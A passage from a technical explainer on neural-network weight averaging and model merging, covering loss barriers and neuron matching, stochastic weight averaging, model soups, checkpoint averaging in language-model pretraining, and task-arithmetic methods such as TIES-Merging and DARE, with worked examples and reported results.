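| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
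| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so REPAIR left a barrier of about 1.5 points. On ImageNet, it left a barrier of 20.1 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the wider version.

The two ResNet-20 rows explain the contradiction. BatchNorm and LayerNorm are layers that keep activations at a standard scale. Once a network is trained, BatchNorm applies a fixed rescaling learned during training, so it doesn't correct the shrunken activations of an averaged network. LayerNorm measures the scale again for every input, which can stop the shrinkage from compounding. *Git Re-Basin* had used LayerNorm in its ResNets, while Singh and Jaggi had used standard ResNets.

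REPAIR makes averaging much more useful, but the corrected network is no longer on the straight line between the two originals. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a correction like this seems necessary at practical widths in networks without LayerNorm. Their results therefore support a looser version of the conjecture that allows rescaling neurons as well as reordering them.

Matching can also combine networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 so that one network trained on 80% of the images from half the classes and 20% from the other half, and the second network trained on the rest. After matching, interpolating between the two produced a network with a lower test loss than either one, but not a higher accuracy. The best interpolated network had a loss of 1.73, which Jordan and colleagues reduced to 1.30 with REPAIR and standard ResNets.

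### Width without matching

Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons, although width is usually thought to help by increasing the number of possible orderings, which makes a good one more likely to exist. With networks widened 16 or 32 times, accuracy at the midpoint was 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals. Weight matching gave a larger drop in three of the four cases, but the differences are uncertain because each case had only three merges. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging also did little harm.

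For example, suppose two networks each have two hidden neurons and output x for positive x. The first uses only its first neuron, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and its other weights are zero. The second uses only its second neuron in the same way. Averaging the networks' weights makes all four weights ½, so each neuron contributes ¼x and the output is ½x. The two neurons don't interfere with each other, and only the scale of the output is wrong.

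Ito and colleagues measured whether real networks behave like this. As width increased, the neurons that were strongly active in the two networks overlapped less, and multiplying one network's activations by the other's weights gave results closer to zero. The scale of the output also shrank, as in the example. This didn't affect which class had the highest score, but it raised the loss. To bring the loss barrier close to zero, the researchers had to multiply the output scores by a constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test set.

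Interpolating without matching required strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. When Ito and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. A difference in weight decay may explain why the networks in *Git Re-Basin* needed matching when these did not. The experiments cover only small image datasets and network widths that few people would use in practice.

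Two wide networks can have a low barrier between them either because their matched neurons are so similar that averaging barely changes them, or because their active neurons overlap so little that the averaged network can keep both sets. In the second case, the low barrier is not evidence that the networks learned the same features.

### Fixing the order in advance

Another way to avoid matching is to make the neurons different from the start, so that every training run puts the same feature in the same place. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues study layers in which the effective weights are

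W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

Here W is trained as usual, F and D are fixed numbers that all runs share, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, one can fix some weights at random constants and train only the others.

The network for |x| needs one neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and another with −1. Suppose F adds +1 to the first neuron's incoming weight and −1 to the second's. Training can then leave both trainable weights at zero. The opposite order requires trainable weights of −2 and +2. Weight decay penalizes these larger weights, so independent runs will tend to end up with the same order, and averaging their weights will work without first matching neurons.

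Fixing some of a network's weights can rule out every exact permutation symmetry. Even then, previous studies had found that independently trained networks can only sometimes be averaged without first matching their neurons. Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to a layer's inputs, which often fill only a small part of the input space. If a neuron does not receive one pixel of an image, for example, it may be able to recover the missing value from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons with different fixed weights can then still learn the same functions. Whether matching is still needed depends on how much larger the weights must become when two neurons exchange roles. If the increase is small, different training runs can still end up with their neurons in different orders.

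### The extra symmetries of transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers consist of several heads, which pass information between tokens (words or pieces of words). A head multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between them:

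score = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The weights affect the score only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix U. The value and output matrices, which determine what information passes, can be transformed similarly without changing the function.

If each matrix is a single number, this is the two-weight network f = a·b·x again, whose equivalent settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to zero. Each matrix has only one weight, so reordering cannot align the two settings. There are also infinitely many equivalent settings, but a layer has only finitely many orderings.

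Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out which of these changes are possible in different kinds of transformer. In basic attention, the only symmetries are reordering the heads and applying invertible matrices within them, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. Many recent models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which places a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens. U must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after this rotation, so it can only rotate and rescale separate pairs of coordinates. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in U from 4,096 to 64. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom, because the rotation does not come between them.

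Tran and colleagues use these results to align transformers before interpolating. They report linear mode connectivity across a range of models and tasks, but whether it appears depends strongly on the position encoding. They criticise Theus and colleagues' (2025) earlier method for matching transformers because it overlooks the symmetries inside each attention head.

### Separately pretrained language models

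Independently trained language models show the same barriers as image classifiers when they are merged without alignment. *On the Limits of Model Merging for Multilinguality in Pre-Training* (2026) reports that plain merging fails for monolingual models pretrained separately. These models were also trained on different languages, so mismatched neurons may not be the only cause.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, pretrained copies of the language model GPT-2 and found a large barrier on the straight line between them. Only paths that were not straight connected the copies at low loss. The study compares two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. AdamW is the standard choice for large models, and Muon is a newer alternative. According to earlier theory, AdamW with weight decay tends towards solutions that limit the size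 of each individual weight. Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

Accordingly, the models trained with AdamW had matrices with a few unusually large singular values, while the singular values in the Muon models were more concentrated. A path between two models trained with the same optimiser could keep that optimiser's pattern throughout, while a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model gradually changed from one pattern to the other. For small two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which every path, straight or curved, between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution must cross a barrier.

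Reordering the rows and columns of a matrix does not change its singular values, so no permutation can make an AdamW model's weights match a Muon model's, which have different singular values. If the loss barrier between the two models were low, the cause would have to be something other than near-identical weights.

### Linearity depends on the coordinates

Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes, but it can create or remove a loss barrier on the straight line between its weights and another network's. Whether the loss stays low along this line therefore depends on both the functions the two networks have learned and which of many equivalent weight vectors represents each function.

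Only the order of one network's units relative to the other's matters. Applying the same permutation to both networks moves every point on the line between them to an equivalent network, so the loss along the line is unchanged. This helps explain why models fine-tuned from one checkpoint rarely need matching. They start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb it. Sharing only the random starting weights is often not enough, as the branching experiment showed.

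The same problem affects task vectors. Suppose fine-tuning the first network for |x| doubles its output on positive inputs by raising the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 2. The task vector adds 1 to that weight and changes nothing else. Adding it to the version with swapped neurons doubles the output on negative inputs instead. The task vector has the intended effect only if it is reordered in the same way as the network.

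## Weight averaging in training and in released models

In practice, developers mostly average networks that come from the same training run or pretrained checkpoint, so their neurons rarely need matching first. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990), who averaged the successive solutions of a noisy optimisation process.

### Averaging along one training run

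Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) for image classifiers. Ordinary training ends with a period in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, shrinks towards zero. SWA replaces this period:

1. Train normally for about three quarters of the usual number of epochs.
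2. Continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high, or that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
3. Save the weights after every epoch, or at the low point of every cycle.
4. Average the saved weights, counting each equally.
5. If the network uses BatchNorm, pass the training data through the averaged network once to set the rescaling again.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ensembles in the last column average the predictions of 6 to 12 networks that Garipov and colleagues saved during a single training run.

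| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% | 74.26% |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% | 79.84% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% | 82.27% |

On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA improved three pretrained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but the originals did not receive ten extra epochs of ordinary training for comparison.

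The average can be accurate even when the saved networks are not. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with a constant learning rate. Its accuracy stayed at about 65%, but averaging its weights from epoch 140 onwards gave a network that scored 81.7%. They argue that SGD with large steps keeps circling a region of good solutions without reaching the middle, where the average lands. The averaged networks often had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary ones, but a lower test error.

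### Why averaging weights resembles averaging outputs

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their outputs. This usually improves accuracy, but ten networks need ten times the computation of one. A network with averaged weights needs only as much computation as a single network. Izmailov and colleagues showed why its outputs can be close to the ensemble's.

Let w̄ be the mean of the weight vectors w₁ to wₙ, and let Δᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ be the deviation of each from the mean. In the Taylor expansion of f(wᵢ) around w̄, the gradient term is ∇f(w̄)ᵀΔᵢ. The deviations sum to zero, so these terms cancel when we average over the n networks, which leaves mainly the second-order terms:

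(1/n) Σ f(wᵢ) − f(w̄) ≈ (1/2n) Σ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ

The gap between the ensemble and the averaged network is therefore second-order in the deviations, while the outputs of any two individual networks differ by a first-order amount. For example, if f = a·b and two networks have weights (0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1), their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21, which differ by 0.40. The mean of these outputs is 1.01 and the averaged network outputs 1.00, so the gap is 0.01. If the deviations are ten times larger, with weights (0, 0) and (2, 2), the outputs differ by 4 and the gap is 1.

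The gap is small when the networks' weights are close together, or when the output is nearly linear along the directions in which the weights differ. It is zero when the networks differ only in the last layer, because the scores are linear in that layer's weights.

For two networks, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derive the gap without approximation. At the midpoint it equals

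∫₀¹ ½ min(t, 1−t) · f″(t) dt

where f″(t) is the second derivative of the output along the line from one network to the other. If f″ is constant, the gap is f″/8. If the output curves upwards on one part of the line and downwards on another, the contributions can cancel, so a zero gap at the midpoint does not prove that the output is linear along the line.

Izmailov and colleagues measured the gap for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. Class probabilities differed by 0.126 on average between consecutive saved networks, and by 0.079 between the averaged network and the ensemble. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, compared with 95.3% for the averaged network and the ensemble. The second-order gap is smaller than the first-order one, as predicted, but far from negligible. Part of it may arise because the ensemble averages probabilities, which are a nonlinear function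 of the class scores, so even a network whose scores were linear in its weights would show some gap.

### Interpolating back towards the pretrained model

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, can classify photographs without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate there but often less accurate on related images such as sketches and sculptures. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, address this with WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the pretrained weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

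θ = (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the mean accuracy on five related datasets, with α = 0.5.

| Model | ImageNet | Related datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then WiSE-FT | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 76.9% |

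In the third row, the interpolated model is exactly an ensemble of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and it beats both on the related datasets. Wortsman and colleagues found that each model tends to be more confident on the kind of data where it is more accurate, so when the two disagree, the ensemble usually gives the better model's prediction.

Interpolating all layers gives a similar pattern, as expected if the weight average behaves roughly like an ensemble. On ImageNet and all five related datasets, the interpolated models were always at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies. This supports the path claim between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

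*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to language models fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. Late checkpoints are more often right on the first attempt, while early ones give more varied answers. Interpolating between their weights to combine these advantages raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

### Model soups

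Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best result. A model soup averages several of them instead. A uniform soup includes every model, which can be disastrous if some of them average badly. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues therefore prefer the greedy soup:

1. Rank the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start with the best one.
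3. Take the next model in the ranking and add it to the average.
4. Keep it if accuracy on the held-out data does not fall, and remove it otherwise.
5. Repeat until no models are left.

They fine-tuned a small version of CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, and the greedy soup kept five of the models.

| Method | ImageNet | Related datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
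| Ensemble of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

They also fine-tuned ViT-G, a much larger image classifier, 58 times. The greedy soup averaged 14 of these models and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the held-out data and 90.93% for a greedy ensemble. The previous record was 90.88%. On the related datasets, the soup scored 85.0% and the ensemble 84.3%.

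Comparing the uniform soup with the ensemble of the same models partially tests linearity. The ensemble averages the models' raw class scores, so if these scores were linear in the weights over the region that the 72 models span, the soup and the ensemble would classify every image identically. The soup was 1.2 points worse than the ensemble on ImageNet and 0.7 points better on the related datasets, and both differences are departures from linearity.

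Wortsman and colleagues' formula for the difference in cross-entropy loss leads to the same conclusion. Leaving out a constant that rescales the scores, it is

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½ α(1−α) (V − C)

C is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between two models. V measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability. With perfectly linear scores, V and C are equal and the difference in loss is zero. The soup has the lower loss only where the loss is more convex than linear scores would make it. In tests on 21 pairs of models, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences when the researchers excluded models trained with the highest learning rate.

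A soup and an ensemble can also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't show. For 20 models that differed only in their random seed, the ensemble was better calibrated than single models, meaning that its confidence better matched how often it was right. The soup was not better calibrated than single models, although it would have had the same calibration as the ensemble if the models' scores were linear in their weights.

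Uniform soups performed badly on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four tasks, 32 times for each combination, with learning rates that varied by a factor of up to 1,000. The uniform soup did not beat the best single model in any of the 20 combinations. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the best T5-large model scored 61.7 and the uniform soup scored 0, which is no better than chance. Greedy soups improved on the best model in half of the combinations and matched it in the rest.

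Barriers between fine-tuned models appeared mainly at high learning rates. The greedy procedure discards such models, so its successes are weak evidence of how often two arbitrary fine-tuned models can be averaged.

### Checkpoint averaging in language-model pretraining

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested averaging at ByteDance on models much larger than those in the earlier studies. They used dense models with up to 70 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with up to 200 billion weights in total. They usually averaged ten checkpoints from the long middle phase of pretraining, when the learning rate is constant.

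On HumanEval, a programming test, averaging raised the score of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6. The 70-billion-weight dense model improved from 85.9 to 91.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These comparisons overstate the benefit of averaging because developers normally reduce the learning rate before releasing a model, which also improves the model.

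Li and colleagues therefore split one run of the 13-billion-weight model after 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept the learning rate constant and the other reduced it, each for another 250 billion tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch outperformed the other branch at first and performed about equally later. Averaging thus mainly saves compute, since developers can estimate how good a model would be after the learning rate falls without running that phase of training.

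Early in training, after 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart were worse than the latest checkpoint, probably because the weights were still changing quickly. Giving recent checkpoints more weight worked best at that stage, but the choice of weighting hardly mattered later in training. *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that equal weighting gave a lower loss than favouring recent checkpoints when pretraining the smallest GPT-2.

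Li and colleagues also used averages as starting points for further training. Fine-tuning a 150-billion-weight model from an average raised its instruction-following score from 36.3 to 38.8, but they could not reproduce gains of this size with other models. In another experiment, they deliberately destabilised a small model with a very high learning rate until its loss jumped and did not recover. When they restarted from the average of three checkpoints saved before the jump, training continued normally.

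### Cancelling noise without linearity

Averaging can improve a network merely by reducing the noise left by training. Suppose the loss rises by ½hx² at a distance x from the best setting along some direction, and SGD noise scatters the checkpoints around this setting with variance σ². Each checkpoint then has an expected excess loss of ½hσ². The mean of k independent checkpoints has variance σ²/k, so its expected excess loss is ½hσ²/k, and averaging ten checkpoints cuts the excess to a tenth. The benefit is smaller if the checkpoints are close together in training and share some of their noise.

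This argument requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the region that the checkpoints cover, but the network's output does not have to be linear in the weights. Let f = w²x, with a correct weight of 1, and suppose two checkpoints have w = 0.6 and w = 1.4. For an input of 1 they output 0.36 and 1.96, so an ensemble that averages these outputs gives 1.16. The squared loss is convex between the two checkpoints, even though the output is quadratic in w. Averaging the weights gives w = 1 and the correct output of 1.

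Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they add a condition that isn't needed. They suggest that averaging works when checkpoints deviate from the best weights in complementary directions. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the deviations of two checkpoints and H is now the Hessian of the loss, their requirement for the average to beat the two checkpoints' mean loss reduces to

(δ₁ − δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ − δ₂) > 0

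If the loss curves upwards in every direction, averaging the weights of any two different checkpoints gives a lower loss than the mean of their two losses. The improvement is larger when the checkpoints' deviations from the minimum offset each other, but convexity alone guarantees some improvement.

If averaging works by cancelling noise, it should help most when the learning rate is high and least after it has fallen. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Sanyal and colleagues (2024) that checkpoint averaging becomes more effective at higher learning rates. Li and colleagues report smaller gains once the learning rate is very low. The method in *WSM* (2025) relies on this link between averaging and the learning rate, and takes a weighted average of checkpoints instead of reducing the learning rate.

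Networks that are close together can also be averaged safely when the loss is not convex. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give this bound for two networks, where S limits how sharply the loss can curve:

L(½(θ₁ + θ₂)) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (S/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

For any smooth loss, averaging two good checkpoints that are close enough together gives a good model, so the success of such an average is very weak evidence that the network is linear in its weights.

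### Merging in released models

Some companies average weights when building the models they release, but they have published little about how much this contributes. Li and colleagues note that the technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 mention merging during pretraining but do not describe the methods in detail.

Cohere describes its procedure more fully in *Command A* (2025), its report on the 111-billion-weight language model of that name. It first fine-tuned one general model to follow instructions. It then trained six copies of this model as experts in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents and answering from retrieved sources, and merged them into one. From the merged model it trained six new experts with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and merged those too. Final training improved the model's style and fixed faults that merging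 had introduced. The finished model's benchmark scores reflect all of these steps, so they don't show how much merging contributed.

Cohere's experts learn different skills, whereas the models in a soup learn the same task. In a linear merge, the experts' shares must add up to 1, so increasing one expert's share leaves less for the others. Cohere also left each expert out of the merge in turn and found "collisions", where one expert made the merged model worse at another's skill. Small differences in the style or formatting of the experts' shared training data could cause these collisions.

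Cohere included some data from other fields in each expert's training to keep the experts from interfering with each other when merged. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than the quality of each one. Much of the merging work went into changing how the experts were trained. Command A is therefore evidence that developers can train experts to be compatible, which is a weaker finding than showing that independently designed fine-tuning runs will combine well.

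## Adding and subtracting task vectors

Task arithmetic adds each model's weight change, multiplied by a coefficient, to the pretrained weights. The coefficients need not add up to 1, as they would in an average. Ilharco and colleagues tested it mainly on three versions of CLIP, the largest being ViT-L/14. They fine-tuned each version on eight image datasets: two of satellite photographs, two of digits, and one each of cars, textures, scenes and traffic signs. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, so fine-tuning required no new output layer and each model kept the architecture of the version it started from.

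The edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ_new

Here τ_new is −τ for subtraction, τ₁ + τ₂ + … for addition, and τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) for an analogy between tasks. For most of the image experiments, the researchers tried 21 values of the scaling coefficient λ, from 0 to 1, and chose one using held-out data.

### Subtraction

Subtracting a task vector should make the model worse at that task and leave its performance on other tasks unchanged. Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet as the control task and chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the pretrained model's ImageNet accuracy. The table gives the mean accuracy on the eight target tasks and the accuracy on ImageNet.

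| Change to CLIP | ViT-B/32, targets | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, targets | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Random vector | 45.7% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Task vector subtracted | 24.0% | 60.9% | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Training to increase the target loss | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The rule for choosing λ guarantees that the drop in ImageNet accuracy is small, so the finding is the large drop on the target tasks. A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but it lowered accuracy on the targets by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

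Subtracting a task vector reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy on MNIST from 76.4% to 2.7%, while random guessing would score about 10%. To score below chance, the edited model must still tell the digits apart to some extent, so subtraction does not simply erase a skill.

Subtracting a task vector τ lowered accuracy more on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it more. This is roughly what would happen if the output changed linearly with the weights, since adding τ and subtracting it would then change the output by equal and opposite amounts.

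The method also worked on text. GPT-2 Large produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples, and in 57% after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its rate to 0.8% and made its predictions of ordinary text only slightly worse. Subtracting a random vector had no effect.

### Addition

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Ilharco and colleagues divided a model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task. Adding two task vectors to CLIP gave an average normalised accuracy of 98.9%. The best model made from all eight task vectors reached 91.2%, while a single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%.

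They also downloaded six T5 language models that others had fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Adding these models' task vectors in pairs gave an average of 96.7%. In another test, they searched 427 public checkpoints for one whose task vector would improve a model already fine-tuned on a text task. The average over four tasks rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

With n task vectors, setting λ to 1/n gives the average of the fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. For eight tasks, λ = 0.3 changes the pretrained weights 2.4 times as much as averaging would, but still applies only 30% of each task vector.

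The random seeds used in fine-tuning hardly affected the results, but the learning rate had a larger effect. As it increased, the accuracy of the model built from the summed task vectors fell faster than that of the individual fine-tuned models, as one would expect if larger weight changes interact more.

### Analogies

An analogy treats a task vector as a sum of parts that other task vectors share. Suppose fine-tuning on labelled Amazon reviews produces a change s for judging sentiment plus a change a for the language of Amazon reviews. Training to predict the text of reviews, without labels, produces l + a on Amazon and l + y on Yelp. Then

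(s + a) + [(l + y) − (l + a)] = s + y

This is the change that labelled Yelp reviews would have produced, obtained without any.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this with three sizes of T5, from Yelp to Amazon and from Amazon to Yelp. On Amazon reviews, T5-base scored 90.8% after fine-tuning on Yelp labels, 92.7% with the analogy and 93.2% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels. Across the six cases, the analogy closed between 20% and 79% of the gap between fine-tuning on the other dataset's labels and fine-tuning on the target dataset's labels. The equation gives all three vectors equal weight, but the analogy worked better in the experiments with a larger coefficient on the sentiment vector.

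*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* also used photographs and sketches of the same classes. For example, the weight change that turns a model for photographs of dogs into one for photographs of lions should also turn a model for sketches of dogs into one for sketches of lions. Applying such changes raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as labelling a hundred examples. For ViT-B/32, nearly all of the gain came on sketches.

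A smaller test combined vectors for queens, men and women to recognise kings, and did the same for the other three categories. The correct label was the word "something", which the pretrained models never chose. With the combined vectors, accuracy ranged from 30% to 100%. The paper compares these results only with the pretrained models, so one of the three vectors alone might have produced much of the gain.

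### Near-orthogonal task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to zero. The similarities were highest for related tasks, such as the two datasets of digits. They speculated that near-orthogonality lets the vectors be added with little interference.

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that task vectors don't interact, because unrelated high-dimensional vectors are nearly always close to orthogonal. For two random vectors with 100 million entries, a typical cosine is about 0.0001. Orthogonal changes can also interact. In the two-weight network f = a·b·x, changes to a and b are orthogonal, but the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of the other.

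Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, tested the idea on CLIP. For each task, they measured how much of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning remained after the task vectors were added together. They found no clear correlation between this and the cosine between the task's vector and the sum.

### TIES-Merging

Interference occurs when adding one task vector makes the model worse at another task. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argue in *TIES-Merging* that it arises at individual weights, where small, unimportant changes from some tasks dilute an important change from another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. They found that keeping only the largest 20% of the entries in a task vector barely affected performance on its own task. Among these entries, signs conflicted even between two models, and conflicts became more common as they added more models.

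Their method has three steps. Take the task vectors (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6, −0.1), and keep the two largest entries of each:

1. **Trim.** Set the smallest entries to zero, which leaves (0.9, −0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.6, 0).
2. **Elect signs.** Add the trimmed vectors to get (1.4, 0.2, 0). The first two entries are positive, so the merged vector will be positive there.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. The first entry is the mean of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. The second is 0.6, because −0.4 has the wrong sign. The result is (0.7, 0.6, 0).

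The plain sum is (1.4, 0.2, 0). In the second weight, TIES-Merging keeps task 2's change and discards task 1's, whereas the sum leaves a small remainder that matches neither change. TIES-Merging then multiplies its result by a tuned λ, as task arithmetic does.

If task vectors combined perfectly, TIES-Merging could only make the result worse. Suppose the output is linear in the weights, f = w·x. Let the input be (0.6, −0.5, 0) for task 1 and (0.4, 0.9, 0) for task 2. Each task vector raises the output on its own input by 0.74 and leaves the other output unchanged, so their plain sum raises both outputs by 0.74, despite the conflicting signs. The TIES-Merging result raises the output by 0.12 on task 1 and 0.82 on task 2.

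In real networks, TIES-Merging usually helps. With tuned coefficients, it raised average accuracy on the eight image tasks from 70.1% to 73.6% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.5% to 86.0% for ViT-L/14. Separately fine-tuned models averaged 90.5% and 94.2%, respectively. For T5-large, average accuracy on seven text tasks rose from 73.3% to 76.9%.

Tuning λ matters at least as much as the repair. Using a fixed λ of 0.4 instead of a tuned one reduced the accuracy of plain task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 from 70.1% to 60.4%, which is worse than averaging the weights. When Yadav and colleagues tested the parts of TIES-Merging separately, setting λ to 1 lowered performance more than removing any one of the three steps.

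Signs seem to carry much of the information. Yadav and colleagues also merged eleven models in which fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights. When they took the signs from a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks, the merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. In practice, anyone who had the jointly trained model would not need to merge.

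Interference grew with the number of tasks. Adding two T5 models caused almost no loss in performance, but every method did worse with more tasks. *BYOM* (2023) found the same trend and saw interference even between similar tasks.

### DARE and redundant changes

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, and each becomes ten times larger.

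This leaves the average effect on a layer unchanged. If Δw_j is the change in the weight on input x_j, the expected change in a neuron's value after dropping and rescaling is

(1−p) · [1/(1−p)] · Σ Δw_j x_j = Σ Δw_j x_j

Any single random draw differs from this expectation, but the errors tend to cancel when a neuron has many inputs. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally to the change, keeping a tenth of them gives a typical error of about 5%, and keeping a hundredth gives about 16%. The relative error is larger when the contributions have opposite signs. Dropping 90% of the changes caused little loss in most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested. Larger models tolerate more dropping, perhaps because they average over more inputs. A 70-billion-weight model fine-tuned for mathematics still worked with 99% of its changes removed, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights did not.

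They conclude that fine-tuning changes are extremely redundant. More precisely, the useful change is spread over so many weights that almost any random tenth of the changes, once rescaled, can replace the full set. The other nine tenths still matter, because dropping 30% or 40% of the changes without rescaling the rest noticeably hurt performance.

The result also depends on the changes being small, usually below 0.002 per weight. Yu and colleagues tested a programming model whose weights had moved much further from the original Llama 2, often by more than 0.01, because of extensive extra training. Dropping 10% of that change reduced its HumanEval score from 63.4 to 0.

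DARE's benefits for merging are less clear. In tests on BERT and a similar model, it changed the average results of five merging methods by −0.03 to +0.84 percentage points. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (Wang, Zou and Li, 2026) found that DARE scored within 0.2 points of plain task arithmetic on three versions of CLIP.

A likely reason is that randomly dropping entries and rescaling the rest doesn't change the expected value of the second-order interaction between two task vectors, δ₁ᵀHδ₂. If each vector keeps a random tenth of its entries, scaled up tenfold, then any pair of entries, one from each vector, survives only 1% of the time, but the product of the two is a hundred times larger.

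### Merging with singular vectors

TIES-Merging and DARE treat a task vector as a long list of numbers, but most of those numbers belong to matrices. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, instead apply singular value decomposition to the change in each layer's matrix:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the input along v, scales it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along u. The v's are orthogonal to each other, and so are the u's. A few terms usually account for most of the change. *Task Singular Vectors* reports that compressing the layer changes to a tenth of their size preserves 99% of the accuracy.

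This decomposition shows how a cosine near zero can hide interference. If one task contributes u₁v₁ᵀ and another u₂v₂ᵀ, the dot product of the two matrices, written out as vectors, is

(u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂)

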